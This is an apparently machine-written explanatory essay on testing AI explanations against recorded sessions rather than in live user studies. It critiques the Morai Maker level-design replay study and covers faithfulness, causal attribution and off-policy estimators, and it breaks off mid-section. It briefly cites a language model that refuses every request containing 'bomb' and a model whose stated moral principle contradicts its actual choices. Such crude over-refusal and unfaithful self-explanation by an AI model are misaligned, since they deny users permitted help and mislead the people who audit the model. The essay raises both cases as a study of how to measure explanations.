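# Testing AI explanations on recorded human-AI interactions instead of in live user studies

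## What it means for an explanation to help, and why it is tested on records

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. An explanation is information given to a person about why a system acts as it does, such as highlighted words in a text, an example from the training data or a plain sentence. The direct way to test an explanation is a live user study, in which researchers give it to some people but not others and compare what the two groups do. Live studies are slow and costly, so researchers also use records of earlier sessions. They compute the explanation a user could have seen at each point and check it against what happened next.

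*Friend, Collaborator, Student, Manager* (Guzdial, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes Morai Maker, a level editor in which a person and an AI partner take turns building a level in the style of Super Mario Bros. Suppose the AI adds two Goombas, the game's small walking enemies, and the lower one seems to float in mid-air. The designer can keep it or delete it. In two studies of the editor, users deleted on average 60 and 45 per cent of what the AI added. Now suppose the editor explains the move by showing a finished level from the training data, one that strongly influenced the part of the network most active in the move. That level also has Goombas in it. *Explainability via Responsibility* (Khadivpour and Guzdial, 2020) suggests that a designer who can match the odd Goomba to those in the training level might decide to keep it.

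No designer in their experiment ever saw such a level. Khadivpour and Guzdial computed the explanations afterwards, for sessions already on file.

The agent is the system whose actions need explaining, such as the AI partner in this scene or a program that sorts patients into sick and healthy. Morai Maker stores every addition and deletion, along with who made it. This kind of record of states, actions and user responses is called a log. Replay evaluation computes explanations for the situations in a log and scores them against what happened next, without new participants.

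### Four things an explanation might do

Whether the older level "helps" depends on what one wants from it. It might accurately describe how the agent chose its move, let the designer predict what the agent will do, change what the designer does (so that the Goomba stays), or improve the joint result, which here is the finished level. People who write about explanations often treat one of these as implying another, but each can be true without the next.

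An explanation that describes a model truly is usually called faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A printout of every weight in the level-design network would be faithful, but no designer could use it to predict a single block. Faithful explanations can fail to help people predict the output of far simpler systems too. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and see how a model's predictions and explanations changed. One of the models was linear, so it did little more than add up a weight for each word. Participants still predicted its output only slightly better than chance, and the explanations did not improve their accuracy.

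Simulatability is the term for how well an observer can predict an agent's output or action, with or without an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it in two ways. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predict what the model will do with an altered version of the input. In both tests the explanation's contribution is a difference:

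gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The subtraction matters because an observer can score well without understanding the agent. If the agent adds ground on nine turns out of ten, an observer who always guesses "ground" is right 90 per cent of the time. Hase and Bansal also kept the explained cases separate from the test cases, because some explanations contain the answer. For example, LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around a single input, displays the predicted probability, which reveals the output.

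An explanation can score well on prediction even if the agent it describes behaves badly. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That is a poor policy, but a one-line explanation of it would be very useful to an auditor.

Predicting what an AI will do also doesn't necessarily change anything. One designer in the Morai Maker study left deliberate gaps in the ground, and the agent kept filling them until he exclaimed, "Quit filling in the gaps!" By then he could presumably see the next block coming. If an explanation had let him foresee it a turn earlier, he would still have had to delete the same blocks. Similarly, in the apartment-price experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), people predicted a simple, transparent model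 better but followed it no more closely.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) uses "actionability" to mean an explanation's power to change what people do. The most important change is in reliance, or how far a person follows the agent. Reliance is appropriate when the agent is right and harmful when it is wrong. For example, a designer might keep a Goomba that spoils the jump beneath it because of the older level. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found in live studies that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct, and that the human-AI team's accuracy barely changed.

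Conversely, an explanation can help users without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, doubt the silly ones and make better decisions, which would improve the joint result.

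Researchers disagree about whether an explanation's truth can be separated from its ability to predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, link the two by expecting a faithful explanation to help an observer predict the model on related inputs. In one of their cases, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted wrongly, and that failure is measurable, whereas nobody can look up the model's "true reasoning" to compare. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, treat truth and prediction separately. They ask whether a language model's explanations of itself help people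 predict it even though they may not be faithful, and find that they do. Separating the two is safer when working with logs, because recorded behaviour can show that an explanation predicts well without showing why.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations by how much of the real situation they keep. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, as when doctors diagnose patients with a system's help. For the level editor, that would mean designers building levels with and without explanations. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, often lay people instead of experts, but simplifies the task. Participants might pick the better of two explanations or do forward simulation. Functionally grounded evaluation has no participants. The researcher picks a formal property,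 such as how few features a model uses, and treats it as a sign of quality.

A study that moves away from the real task relies on a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one of interest. A count of features is an obvious proxy, but proxies are easier to overlook in studies with human participants. If the aim is better decisions, how well people predict an AI's answer is also a proxy. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that results from a prediction task did not carry over to a decision task built on the same food pictures. They point out that a prediction task forces people to attend to the AI, while someone making a decision can ignore it.

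Replay evaluation is a test without participants, although the log contains states from real users at the real task and their decisions to keep or delete. In that respect a replay is closer to real use than many laboratory experiments. But no person sees the explanation during a replay, so the evaluation needs a substitute for a person's response. Khadivpour and Guzdial used a formula that counts small patches shared by the explanation and the agent's next action. Others use a trained model or language model as the observer, which receives the explanation and makes the prediction in place of a person. In *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Plumb and colleagues place such simulations between proxy metrics and user studies. They argue that an explanation must contain the relevant information to be useful to anyone, so a simulation can rule out methods that lack it. They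 also concede that their trained observer leaves out the psychological factors that shape how people reason about explanations.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought tests without people were most appropriate after human experiments had validated the property being tested. They also accepted such tests when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. The level-design replay has to be justified by the immaturity of its method, because Khadivpour and Guzdial had no human data linking patch overlap to what designers understand.

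### Why researchers put off live studies

Live tests of explanations are rare, though probably not as rare as one much-quoted figure suggests. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for signs of human testing, and confirmed a human evaluation in 128, or 0.7 per cent. But the search looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", and "study" was not on the list, so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned a "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. That figure is probably more accurate for prominent work, but it still means that most methods are not tested on people.

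Researchers most often cite cost as the reason for testing on records, but for some tasks it is a weak reason. Buçinca and colleagues paid 200 online workers two dollars each for their prediction task. In the first apartment-price experiment, 1,250 participants received $2.50 each, a little over $3,000 in total. Studies cost more when the intended users are specialists. Suh and colleagues found several evaluations that relied on two or three domain experts, and they note that experts who did not help build the tool are hard to recruit.

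The second Morai Maker study recruited successfully but still failed to establish whether explanations helped people use the agent, which was one of its aims. Guzdial and colleagues contacted 24 designers with published games. Sixteen agreed to take part, and network faults reduced that number to fourteen. A staff member was available to translate the system's output into ordinary language on request, but only three designers asked. The rest made up their own theories about the agent.

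Live studies can also test only a few conditions. Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods on two kinds of data, which split 32 students across ten conditions. Even with more than 2,100 responses, the margins of error were about 8 to 13 percentage points either way, larger than nearly every change they measured. Replaying records avoids this limit. Khadivpour and Guzdial compared each explanation with 20 randomly chosen levels, and testing a different layer of the network would have required only more computing time.

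Live studies also need ethics approval, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list the time and cost of getting it among the things that may put human experiments beyond a machine-learning researcher's means. Some comparisons would not be approved at all. Using randomly chosen explanations as a control condition would be reckless at a hospital bedside, for example, though it is harmless in a game editor. Replaying recorded interactions avoids this risk because nobody acts on the explanations.

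Most of these are reasons to postpone a live study. Khadivpour and Guzdial called a human study the natural way to evaluate their system but wanted some evidence of its value first. Two years later, *Responsibility* (Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial, 2022) tested a general version of the method, first with a second neural network as a stand-in observer and then with online workers. The workers' task was image classification, not level design.

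### Two questions for a log

Researchers bring two different questions to a log, and the log is much better equipped for one of them.

One way to test whether an explanation predicts the agent is to compute the explanation at one turn and compare it with the agent's action at the next, which is already on record. Using the next action instead of the one being explained also keeps the answer from leaking into the test. The comparison needs a baseline, such as randomly chosen levels, for the same reason that simulatability needs accuracy without the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers list some limits of next-action prediction: the action may be easy to guess, and when an agent takes hundreds of steps towards a goal, a single step reveals little about where it is heading. A high score means that the explanation contains information about the agent's next action, but it doesn't show that a designer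 glancing at an old level would extract that information.

Khadivpour and Guzdial used changes of mind to study whether an explanation would have changed what the user did. They searched the logs for additions that a designer kept and later deleted, or deleted and later put back, on the theory that more context might have prevented the wrong first choice. They then checked whether the explanation resembled the changes made to the level between the two decisions. The designers never saw the explanation, so the log has no record of a response to it. Even when the explanation resembles what came later, concluding that the designer would have chosen differently requires an assumption about how people use such examples, and that assumption cannot be tested on the log. Neither comparison involves scoring the finished level.

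## The level-design replay study

Khadivpour and Guzdial reused logs from two earlier Morai Maker studies for their two tests, one on the agent's next action and one on decisions that designers reversed. They describe these logs as the only public data from people building levels with a machine-learning partner.

### The two logs

Guzdial, Liao and Riedl (2018), in *Co-Creative Level Design via Machine Learning*, describe how they collected the earlier log. Ninety-one people, mostly students, took part, and 84 of them used the AI in both their sessions. Each session paired the participant with one of three agents. A Markov chain chose each tile from the other three tiles in a two-by-two square. A Bayesian network, which models how likely things are to occur together, placed whole shapes according to their usual positions relative to one another. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, took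 in almost the whole level and predicted tiles one by one. All three agents could add to a level but not delete from it, and the Markov chain and the LSTM could add at most 30 tiles a turn.

Network faults corrupted some of the files, leaving 122 usable sessions. Guzdial and colleagues set aside both sessions of 11 participants for testing and kept the other 100 for training. They cut the levels into chunks 40 tiles wide and 15 high, which gave 1,501 training samples and 242 test samples. They used the training samples to build a fourth agent, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across a grid). They trained it with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards how good each possible action is. The final reward was 1 or −1, depending on which of their two partners participants had said they would rather use again. Each AI addition that a participant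 deleted lowered the reward by 0.1.

The 2019 log comes from the study in which Guzdial and colleagues gave this fourth agent to 14 designers with published games. The agent kept learning as they worked, gaining 0.1 for each addition a designer kept and losing 0.1 for each one deleted. It could not repeat a deleted addition during the session. This log supplied 69 test samples. Khadivpour and Guzdial contrast these designers with the "novices" of 2018, although 62 per cent of the 2018 participants had designed a Mario level before.

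Guzdial and colleagues had already used the 2018 log for another kind of replay. They ran all the agents through the 242 test samples, crediting an agent when the log contained a reaction to the same addition and giving it zero otherwise. The new network earned on average 53.9 per cent of the highest possible reward, and the three older agents earned roughly zero. The replay put the Markov chain slightly behind the LSTM. Live participants had leaned the other way. Of the 56 who tried the Markov chain, 32 would rather reuse it than their other partner, compared with 24 of 56 for the LSTM. The live differences were not statistically significant, so they don't clearly contradict the replay result, but they don't confirm it either. The 2018 paper also acknowledges that such a simulation assumes people would finish with the same level whatever the AI did. Khadivpour and Guzdial's tests rest on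 the same assumption.

### Choosing the level to show

Khadivpour and Guzdial trained a network with the same architecture on the 2018 data, one sample at a time. After each sample they recorded how much every weight had changed, then added up each sample's changes over all of training. They treated the sample with the largest total for a given weight as the one most responsible for that weight.

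They summed the signed changes and took absolute values only at the end. If a sample raised a weight by 0.3 on one pass through the data and lowered it by 0.3 on another, its total would be zero. In the general version of the method from 2022, Khadivpour and colleagues summed the absolute changes, which would give the same sample 0.6. The two versions can therefore pick different examples from the same training run.

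To explain an action, the researchers fed the current chunk of the level into the trained network. Its first layer has eight filters, each a block of 4 by 4 by 34 weights, because each position can hold one of 34 components, such as ground, a pipe or a Goomba. Each filter produces a 40-by-15 map of responses, and the filter with the strongest map counts as the most activated. Each of that filter's 544 weights has its own most responsible training sample, and the most frequent of these is the most responsible training example for the action. The designer would see the finished level from the session that sample came from.

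A sample can win this vote with a small share of the weights. For example, if one sample had the largest effect on 60 of the 544 weights and no other sample had the largest effect on more than 50, the first sample's level would become the explanation.

The method can produce at most eight different levels, ties aside, from the 100 training sessions, because the vote takes place within just one of the eight first-layer filters. The current state of the level affects the explanation only by determining which filter responds most strongly. Khadivpour and Guzdial chose the first layer because it works most directly on the structure of the level, and they suggest trying the other layers or showing several levels at once. The method doesn't use the last layer, which turns the filters' output into actual additions and holds most of the network's weights, to choose a level.

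They also acknowledge that the result depends on the order in which the samples arrived during training, so it reflects one training run and not the quality of the sample. A filter might also respond strongly because it signals *against* an action, in which case the designer would see a level that had taught the agent what to avoid.

Neither log contains actions by the network that Khadivpour and Guzdial trained. The 2019 agent had the same design but changed as it learned from each designer, and the 2018 actions came from three quite different systems. Khadivpour and Guzdial treated all these actions as if their network had produced them. They argued that success on the 2018 log would make the network a good surrogate for the three older agents. However, the Markov chain had learned from existing game levels, so a level that a 2018 participant built cannot be the reason for any of the chain's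 actions, and the tests on that log can measure only resemblance.

### Predicting the agent's next action

The prediction test treats the most responsible level as a sketch of what the agent is working towards. Khadivpour and Guzdial computed the level for one test sample and compared it with the agent's action in the next. They also compared that action with 20 randomly chosen training levels. Their measure is the local overlap ratio:

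local overlap ratio = matched three-by-three patches ÷ non-empty three-by-three patches in the action

Two patches match only if all nine cells are identical. Once matched, neither patch can be matched again, so a single staircase in a level cannot count twice.

Suppose the agent adds a single Goomba in open space. Nine three-by-three windows include it, one for each position it can take within the window, so the action has nine non-empty patches. If the training level has a Goomba with only air around it, all nine match and the ratio is 1. If that Goomba is standing on the ground instead, only the three windows with the Goomba in their bottom row match. The other six include ground, which the action lacks because it consists only of what the agent added. The ratio falls to 3/9, or 0.33. With a different enemy in the same spot, the ratio would be 0. A designer might find all three training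 levels equally informative.

The measure can also give scores that are too high. Long stretches of plain ground match in almost any level and reveal little about the agent. This is probably one reason even random levels scored 0.38 on the 2018 log.

Khadivpour and Guzdial kept only cases in which the next action added more than ten components, because they wanted to study serious changes. This reduced the 2018 log from 242 samples to 38 and the 2019 log from 69 to 46. The Bayesian network almost always added less than the Markov chain or the LSTM, so most of the 38 cases probably involve one of those two. It is unclear whether the "next" action in the 2018 log comes from a later turn or from a neighbouring chunk of the same turn.

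The most responsible level beat the random levels in 30 of the 38 cases (78.94 per cent) and 31 of the 46 (reported as 67.29 per cent, but it should be 67.39). The mean ratios were 0.4653 against 0.3841 for the 2018 log and 0.2880 against 0.2472 for the 2019 log.

Khadivpour and Guzdial do not say whether a level won by beating the average of the 20 random levels or the best of them. They describe comparing one level against 20 as a disadvantage, which it would be only if the level had to beat the best. But a level that usually beat the best of 20 would have a much larger lead in the mean ratios, so they probably used the average.

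The method did better on the 2018 log, whose actions came from other systems. Khadivpour and Guzdial attribute the lower ratios in 2019 to more varied behaviour from both the professional designers and the adaptive agent. Another likely cause is that all the training levels come from the 2018 study, where the Markov chain, the Bayesian network and the LSTM had helped to build them. These systems' later actions would share patterns with those levels. That would also raise the scores of random levels, which were higher on the 2018 log.

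Khadivpour and Guzdial argue that small differences in the ratio look large, and that a difference of 0.04 means 20 more matching patches. That would require an action with 20 ÷ 0.04 = 500 non-empty patches. A chunk of 40 by 15 tiles has only 38 × 13 = 494 three-by-three windows, so the agent would have to leave almost no window empty. One component touches at most nine windows, so 11 components touch at most 99, and 0.04 of 99 is about four patches. If the 11 components form a row of ground along the bottom of the chunk, they touch 13 windows, and the difference shrinks to half a patch. The gap on the 2018 log was twice as large, at 0.08. With a cap of 30 tiles a turn, that gap could reach 22 patches only if the agent scattered its tiles so widely that no window held two of them. For many of the actions in the test, a designer would have had at most a handful of extra matches to notice.

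### Decisions that designers reversed

Khadivpour and Guzdial found the reversals by comparing each early decision with the finished level. They call an AI addition a "false positive" if the user kept it at first but it is missing from the finished level, and a "false negative" if the user deleted it at first but it appears in the finished level.

For each reversal, they identified three states. The introduction state is the level just before the agent made the addition. The contradiction state is the level at the moment of the reversal. The difference state contains everything either partner changed between those two levels. They then measured the overlap between the difference state and the most responsible level, again with 20 random levels for comparison.

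Suppose the agent adds a Goomba on turn three and the designer keeps it. The designer then builds a staircase, the agent adds pipes, and on turn seven the designer deletes the Goomba. The difference state contains the staircase and the pipes. If the most responsible level also has a staircase and pipes, it scores well. The idea is that a designer who had seen that level on turn three would have known where the design was going and deleted the Goomba at once.

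The score doesn't show whether the explanation would have made the designer more or less likely to keep the addition, though. In Khadivpour and Guzdial's illustration, the designer keeps an odd Goomba because it matches the Goombas in the training level. For a false positive, keeping the addition is the wrong choice. Of the 88 reversals in the two logs, 78 were false positives, so in most cases the explanation would have had to make the designer more doubtful about the addition, and a level full of similar structures could easily do the opposite.

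A designer who reverses a decision may not have made a mistake. Designers change their plans, and some kept additions to experiment with them. One participant in the 2019 study told Guzdial and colleagues that he was looking for ways to make the AI's additions fit. If he later gave up on one, the log would show a false positive, but better information on turn three might not have changed anything. In the 2019 study, the agent could not repeat a deleted addition, so only the designer could restore it. Neither paper on the 2018 study mentions such a rule, so the agent may have put back some of the "restored" tiles that were counted as false negatives.

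The 2018 log contained 24 false positives and five false negatives, and the 2019 log contained 54 and five. The most responsible level beat the random levels in 65.51 per cent of the 29 cases from 2018 and 59.32 per cent of the 59 from 2019. It beat them on all five false negatives in 2019 but on only one of the five in 2018. Khadivpour and Guzdial suggest that the 2019 result may be partly due to the agent, which was the same kind they used to compute the explanations. But for the far more numerous false positives, the totals imply 18 wins out of 24 in 2018 and 30 out of 54 in 2019, so the method did better in the year without that kind of agent. Khadivpour and Guzdial also point to 15 false positives from 2019 on which the chosen level scored about 1.5 times as well as the random ones, but these are selected good cases from a set of 54 in which the method failed to win 24 times.

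### How far the wins exceed chance

Khadivpour and Guzdial report no significance tests, so the p-values in the last column come from a sign test, a rough substitute. Each p-value is the probability that tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the wins and losses did.

| Test | Log | Wins | Mean ratio, most responsible level | Mean ratio, random levels | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
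| Next action | 2018 | 30 of 38 | 0.4653 | 0.3841 | p ≈ 0.0005 |
| Next action | 2019 | 31 of 46 | 0.2880 | 0.2472 | p ≈ 0.03 |
| Reversed decisions | 2018 | 19 of 29 | 0.1717 | 0.1647 | p ≈ 0.14 |
| Reversed decisions | 2019 | 35 of 59 | 0.2665 | 0.2328 | p ≈ 0.19 |

Taken at face value, the next-action results are better than chance, but neither result on reversed decisions clearly is. Pooling the reversed decisions gives 54 wins out of 88 and a p-value of about 0.04, which is suggestive. But all of these figures are probably too optimistic, because the cases differ from coin tosses in several ways.

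A level with no special connection to the action could beat the average of 20 random levels more or less than half the time, depending on how the scores are distributed. Suppose 16 of the 20 score 0.4 and the other four, which have no floor, score 0. The average is 0.32, and a random level from the same pool beats it four times out of five, about the win rate on the 2018 log. If a few levels scored unusually high instead, a random level would win less than half the time, and the real results would be stronger than they look. Khadivpour and Guzdial do not report the distribution of scores. Ranking the chosen level among the 20 would have avoided the problem, because a random level is equally likely to land at any rank.

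The cases are also not independent. The 38 next-action cases from 2018 come from at most 11 people, and the 46 from 2019 come from at most 14. Consecutive turns in a session share most of their scenery and reflect the same designer's habits. Reversals may be even less independent. If the agent places a row of five blocks in one turn and the designer later deletes the whole row at once, all five blocks have the same introduction, contradiction and difference states, so counting them separately would count one comparison five times.

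The limit of eight levels is probably the most serious problem. If one filter responds most strongly to most chunks, most of the cases compare the same level with random ones. That level might be longer or busier than average. The overlap ratio divides by the number of patches in the action but doesn't adjust for the size of the level, so a busy level has an advantage whatever the agent does next. Khadivpour and Guzdial could have checked this by shuffling the chosen levels among the cases. If the win rate had stayed near 79 per cent, the match between level and situation would have contributed nothing.

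Random levels are also an easy baseline to beat. In both studies, participants built either an above-ground or an underground level, so roughly half of the random levels were of the wrong type. Any method that picked the right type would have an advantage, even if it didn't inspect the network's training. A nearest-neighbour baseline would have been harder to beat. It would find the training session whose level looked most like the current one and show how that level ended. If it had matched the agent's next action just as well, the record of weight changes would have added nothing beyond the similarity between levels. Khadivpour and colleagues included a nearest-neighbour baseline and 300 human participants in their 2022 study of image classification.

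### What the designers never saw

The overlap ratio counts matches anywhere in the training level, and a designer might miss some of them, such as a three-by-three corner of a staircase at the far end. Khadivpour and Guzdial also acknowledge the opposite possibility, that people might see meaning in a level that the measure cannot capture. The study had no human readers, so it cannot establish which is more common.

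The logs contain almost no data that could fill this gap. The 2018 editor gave no explanations. Three designers requested explanations from staff in 2019, but Guzdial and colleagues based these on the agent's confidence, the most activated filter and the four-by-four slice of the level that had most influenced an addition, not on a finished training level.

Khadivpour and Guzdial say they need a study with human participants to validate the results fully. They suggest replacing the designer with a second AI agent as a simpler next step, and note that they tested only one game. Yet they conclude that their first evaluation demonstrates that the method can help people predict the agent. The data support only the narrower claim that the chosen levels shared somewhat more small patches with the agent's next large action than random levels did.

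### Whether the training example caused the action

The method is meant to show what the agent learned that led it to act as it did, so its explanations are causal claims. If an explanation is correct, an agent trained without the example it cites should act differently, or at least be less inclined to act the same way. The direct check is to retrain the network without that example and see whether the action changes. Khadivpour and Guzdial did not do this, although eight extra training runs would have covered every explanation the method could give, ties aside.

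A driving study from November 2026 shows what such a check looks like. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained an agent to drive in CARLA, a traffic simulator. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every combination of a state s and an action a, which estimates the long-run reward of taking that action in that state. After each step in training, the entry changes by this rule:

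Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the change. Irfan and colleagues logged every update, so they could repeat the whole calculation exactly, leaving out or altering any updates they chose.

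The researchers studied bad experiences, meaning updates in which something went wrong, such as a collision or a wheel over the edge of the road. They compared the trained agent with one version that skipped those updates and another that kept them but cancelled their penalties. On the full route, which had four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, the trained agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while neither altered version reached it from any. In three of the six training stages, however, the versions' results differed by at most two starting positions.

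Irfan and colleagues then looked at single decisions shortly before an altered version failed. For each decision, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the trained agent's choice if the experiences, or just their penalties, were removed. They found such a group for all 47 decisions, and it typically contained a single experience. In 46 cases, the agent switched to the action that the failing version had taken. In one case, the agent had braked and steered left when it could have driven straight. In training episode 435, driving straight from the same state had taken it off the road. Without that record, the agent preferred to go straight. When the record was kept but its penalty was cancelled, the agent still steered left, but its preference shrank from 6.14 points to 0.48.

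Irfan and colleagues added a control that resembles Khadivpour and Guzdial's random levels. Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the decision, which is expected with a table because most updates affect entries unrelated to the choice. In a closer control, they removed *ordinary* experiences of the rejected action in the same state. This changed the choice in 6 of the 26 decisions where such experiences existed, so the bad experiences were not always the only ones that mattered.

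They also took nine runs in which an altered version of the agent had been about to fail, and handed control of the car to the trained agent at the point of decision. The trained agent reached the goal in three of them. Without the experiences that explained the decision, the agent failed in all nine.

This is much better evidence of cause than a sum of weight changes. But bad experiences made up more than a fifth of the updates on the full route, and Irfan and colleagues did not try removing an equal number of ordinary ones, so part of the drop from 33 to 0 may come from the amount of missing training. Many decisions were also close to ties, so a small change could reverse them. The study shows that episode 435 affected the agent, but it had no human participants, so it cannot show that a developer who read about the episode would predict the car's behavior any better.

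Irfan and colleagues also point out that they edited a fixed log. A car that had never run off the road in episode 435 might have explored differently afterwards and gathered different experiences. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) gives a simple case in which a learner receives a reward, updates itself and acts again. To find out what the first reward contributed, one can cancel its effect and either keep the second round as it happened or let the altered learner act again. The two methods give the same answer when the data come from a fixed source, but when the learner gathers its own data, their answers can differ even on whether the first reward helped or harmed. Rege proves that replaying fixed logs cannot in general recover the answer one would get by letting the learner act again.

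The level-design network learned from sessions that people had already completed with other agents. Nothing it did could alter its training data, so retraining it without one sample would be a fair test. This would not be a fair test of what the 2019 agent learned while designers were using it. If a designer had kept an early block instead of deleting it, the agent might have proposed something else on the next turn, and the designer would have responded to that, but the log contains only the session that took place.

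Exact replay, as used in *D'BEAST*, generally isn't possible for neural networks without retraining, so researchers estimate the effect of removing data. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such estimates work for two simulated robots. They removed groups of training samples, retrained the agents with newly collected data and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, a popular estimate called TracIn scored 0.055 for one robot and 0.138 for the other. Their own, more careful estimate scored about 0.19 and 0.22.

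TracIn measures whether a training sample pushed the network towards a given outcome, but Khadivpour and Guzdial's score measures only how far the sample moved the weights of one filter, whether or not that made the agent more likely to place the Goomba. Liu and colleagues did not test that score, and they studied robots, which differ greatly from a level editor. But if estimates designed to predict the effect of removal perform this poorly, a score that doesn't account for the action needs its own removal test before anyone tells a designer that a level is the reason for the agent's move.

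## When records can show what an explanation would have changed

Even if Khadivpour and Guzdial had retrained their network and confirmed that an old level caused the odd Goomba, they would not have known whether a designer who saw that level would have kept the Goomba. That depends on how a person responds to an explanation, which a log can show only under certain conditions.

### Why a log without explanations is not enough

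For each turn, let y(1) be 1 if the user would make a mistake after seeing the explanation and 0 if not, and let y(0) be the corresponding value if the same user sees no explanation. The effect of the explanation on that turn is y(1) − y(0). No log contains both values for the same turn, because the user either saw the explanation or didn't, so researchers try to estimate an average effect. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in people's accuracy with and without it.

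The level-design logs contain only y(0). Suppose that on 400 turns when an agent's confidence was low, users, who saw no explanations, made mistakes 45 per cent of the time. Explanations might have cut that rate to 30 per cent, or raised it to 60 per cent by making bad suggestions look sensible. The log would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of it can show which is true. More turns of the same kind would make the 45 per cent estimate more precise but would not help estimate the error rate with explanations.

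Even when logs include explanations, a simple comparison of turns with and without them can mix the effect of an explanation with the reasons it appeared. If users have to ask for an explanation, those who ask may be more confused or more curious than the rest. If the system shows explanations when the agent is unsure, the explained turns will also be the harder ones.

Showing explanations at random removes this problem, because the turns with and without an explanation are then alike on average in difficulty, user skill and everything else that nobody recorded. A difference in errors larger than chance would produce must come from the explanation. Such a log is the record of a live experiment, but researchers can reuse its responses to evaluate many different rules for showing explanations, including rules nobody had thought of when the sessions took place.

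### The replay estimator

A policy is a rule that determines what to show in each situation. The logging policy is the one that was running when the data were collected, and the target policy is the one being evaluated. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under a logging policy to estimate how well a different target policy would do. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes it as most valuable when a controlled experiment with the new policy would be impractical or unethical.

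The simplest method comes from Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, who wanted to compare ways of choosing the main story on Yahoo's front page. For some visitors, Yahoo had picked the story at random. Li and colleagues went through these visits one by one and worked out which story the new policy would have chosen. If it was the story the visitor had actually seen, they kept the visit, and otherwise they discarded it. The click rate among the kept visits was their estimate. For explanations and user errors, the same estimate is:

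replay estimate = user errors on matching turns ÷ number of matching turns

When K options are equally likely, every visit has a 1/K chance of matching the policy's choice, regardless of who the visitor is or which option the policy prefers, so the kept visits are a fair sample. Li and colleagues proved that if visits are independent, any sequence of kept visits is as likely in the replay as it would be if the policy ran live. On average, the method can use one in every K logged visits, which is half the log when the only choice is whether to show an explanation (K = 2).

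In an invented log of 1,000 turns, the agent's confidence was low on 400 and high on 600, and a coin toss decided whether the user saw an explanation.

| Agent's confidence | Explanation | Turns | User errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Low | No | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| High | Yes | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| High | No | 300 | 30 | 10% |

The policy "never show an explanation" matches the 500 turns without one. Users made 90 + 30 = 120 errors on those turns, a rate of 24 per cent. "Always show one" matches the other 500 turns, on which users made 60 + 36 = 96 errors, or 19.2 per cent. "Show one only when confidence is low" matches the 200 explained turns at low confidence and the 300 unexplained turns at high confidence. Users made 60 + 30 = 90 errors on these, or 18 per cent. The log is enough to evaluate this selective policy even though no user in it worked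 under that policy.

The selective policy does best because explanations slightly increased errors when the agent was confident, but the evidence for that increase is weak. If the turns are independent, the 15-point benefit at low confidence is more than three times its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance), so it is probably real. The 2-point harm at high confidence is smaller than its standard error of about 2.6 points. A difference of that size would reach two standard errors only with about 6,500 turns in total, instead of 1,000. The log is therefore good evidence for showing explanations when the agent is unsure, but it has too few turns to determine whether to hide them when the agent is confident.

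### Weighting by propensity

Few companies would randomize everything their users see. Suppose instead that the system showed explanations on 80 per cent of the low-confidence turns and 25 per cent of the high-confidence ones, and that users responded at the same rates as before. The log would then contain 470 turns with an explanation, 114 of them with errors (24.3 per cent), and 530 turns without one, 81 of them with errors (15.3 per cent). Explanations would seem to greatly increase errors, although always showing them would reduce errors from 24 to 19.2 per cent. The comparison misleads because most of the explained turns were hard ones.

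Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this. The propensity is the probability with which the logging policy made the choice that it made in that situation. The method counts each turn more heavily the less likely its choice was:

estimated error rate = (1/n) Σ [π(a | x) ÷ p(a | x)] y

The sum runs over all n turns in the log. On each turn, x is the situation, a is what the system showed, and y is 1 if the user made an error and 0 otherwise. The propensity is p(a | x), and π(a | x) is the probability that the target policy would have made the same choice. If the target policy is deterministic, π is 1 on turns where its choice matches the logged one and 0 on all others.

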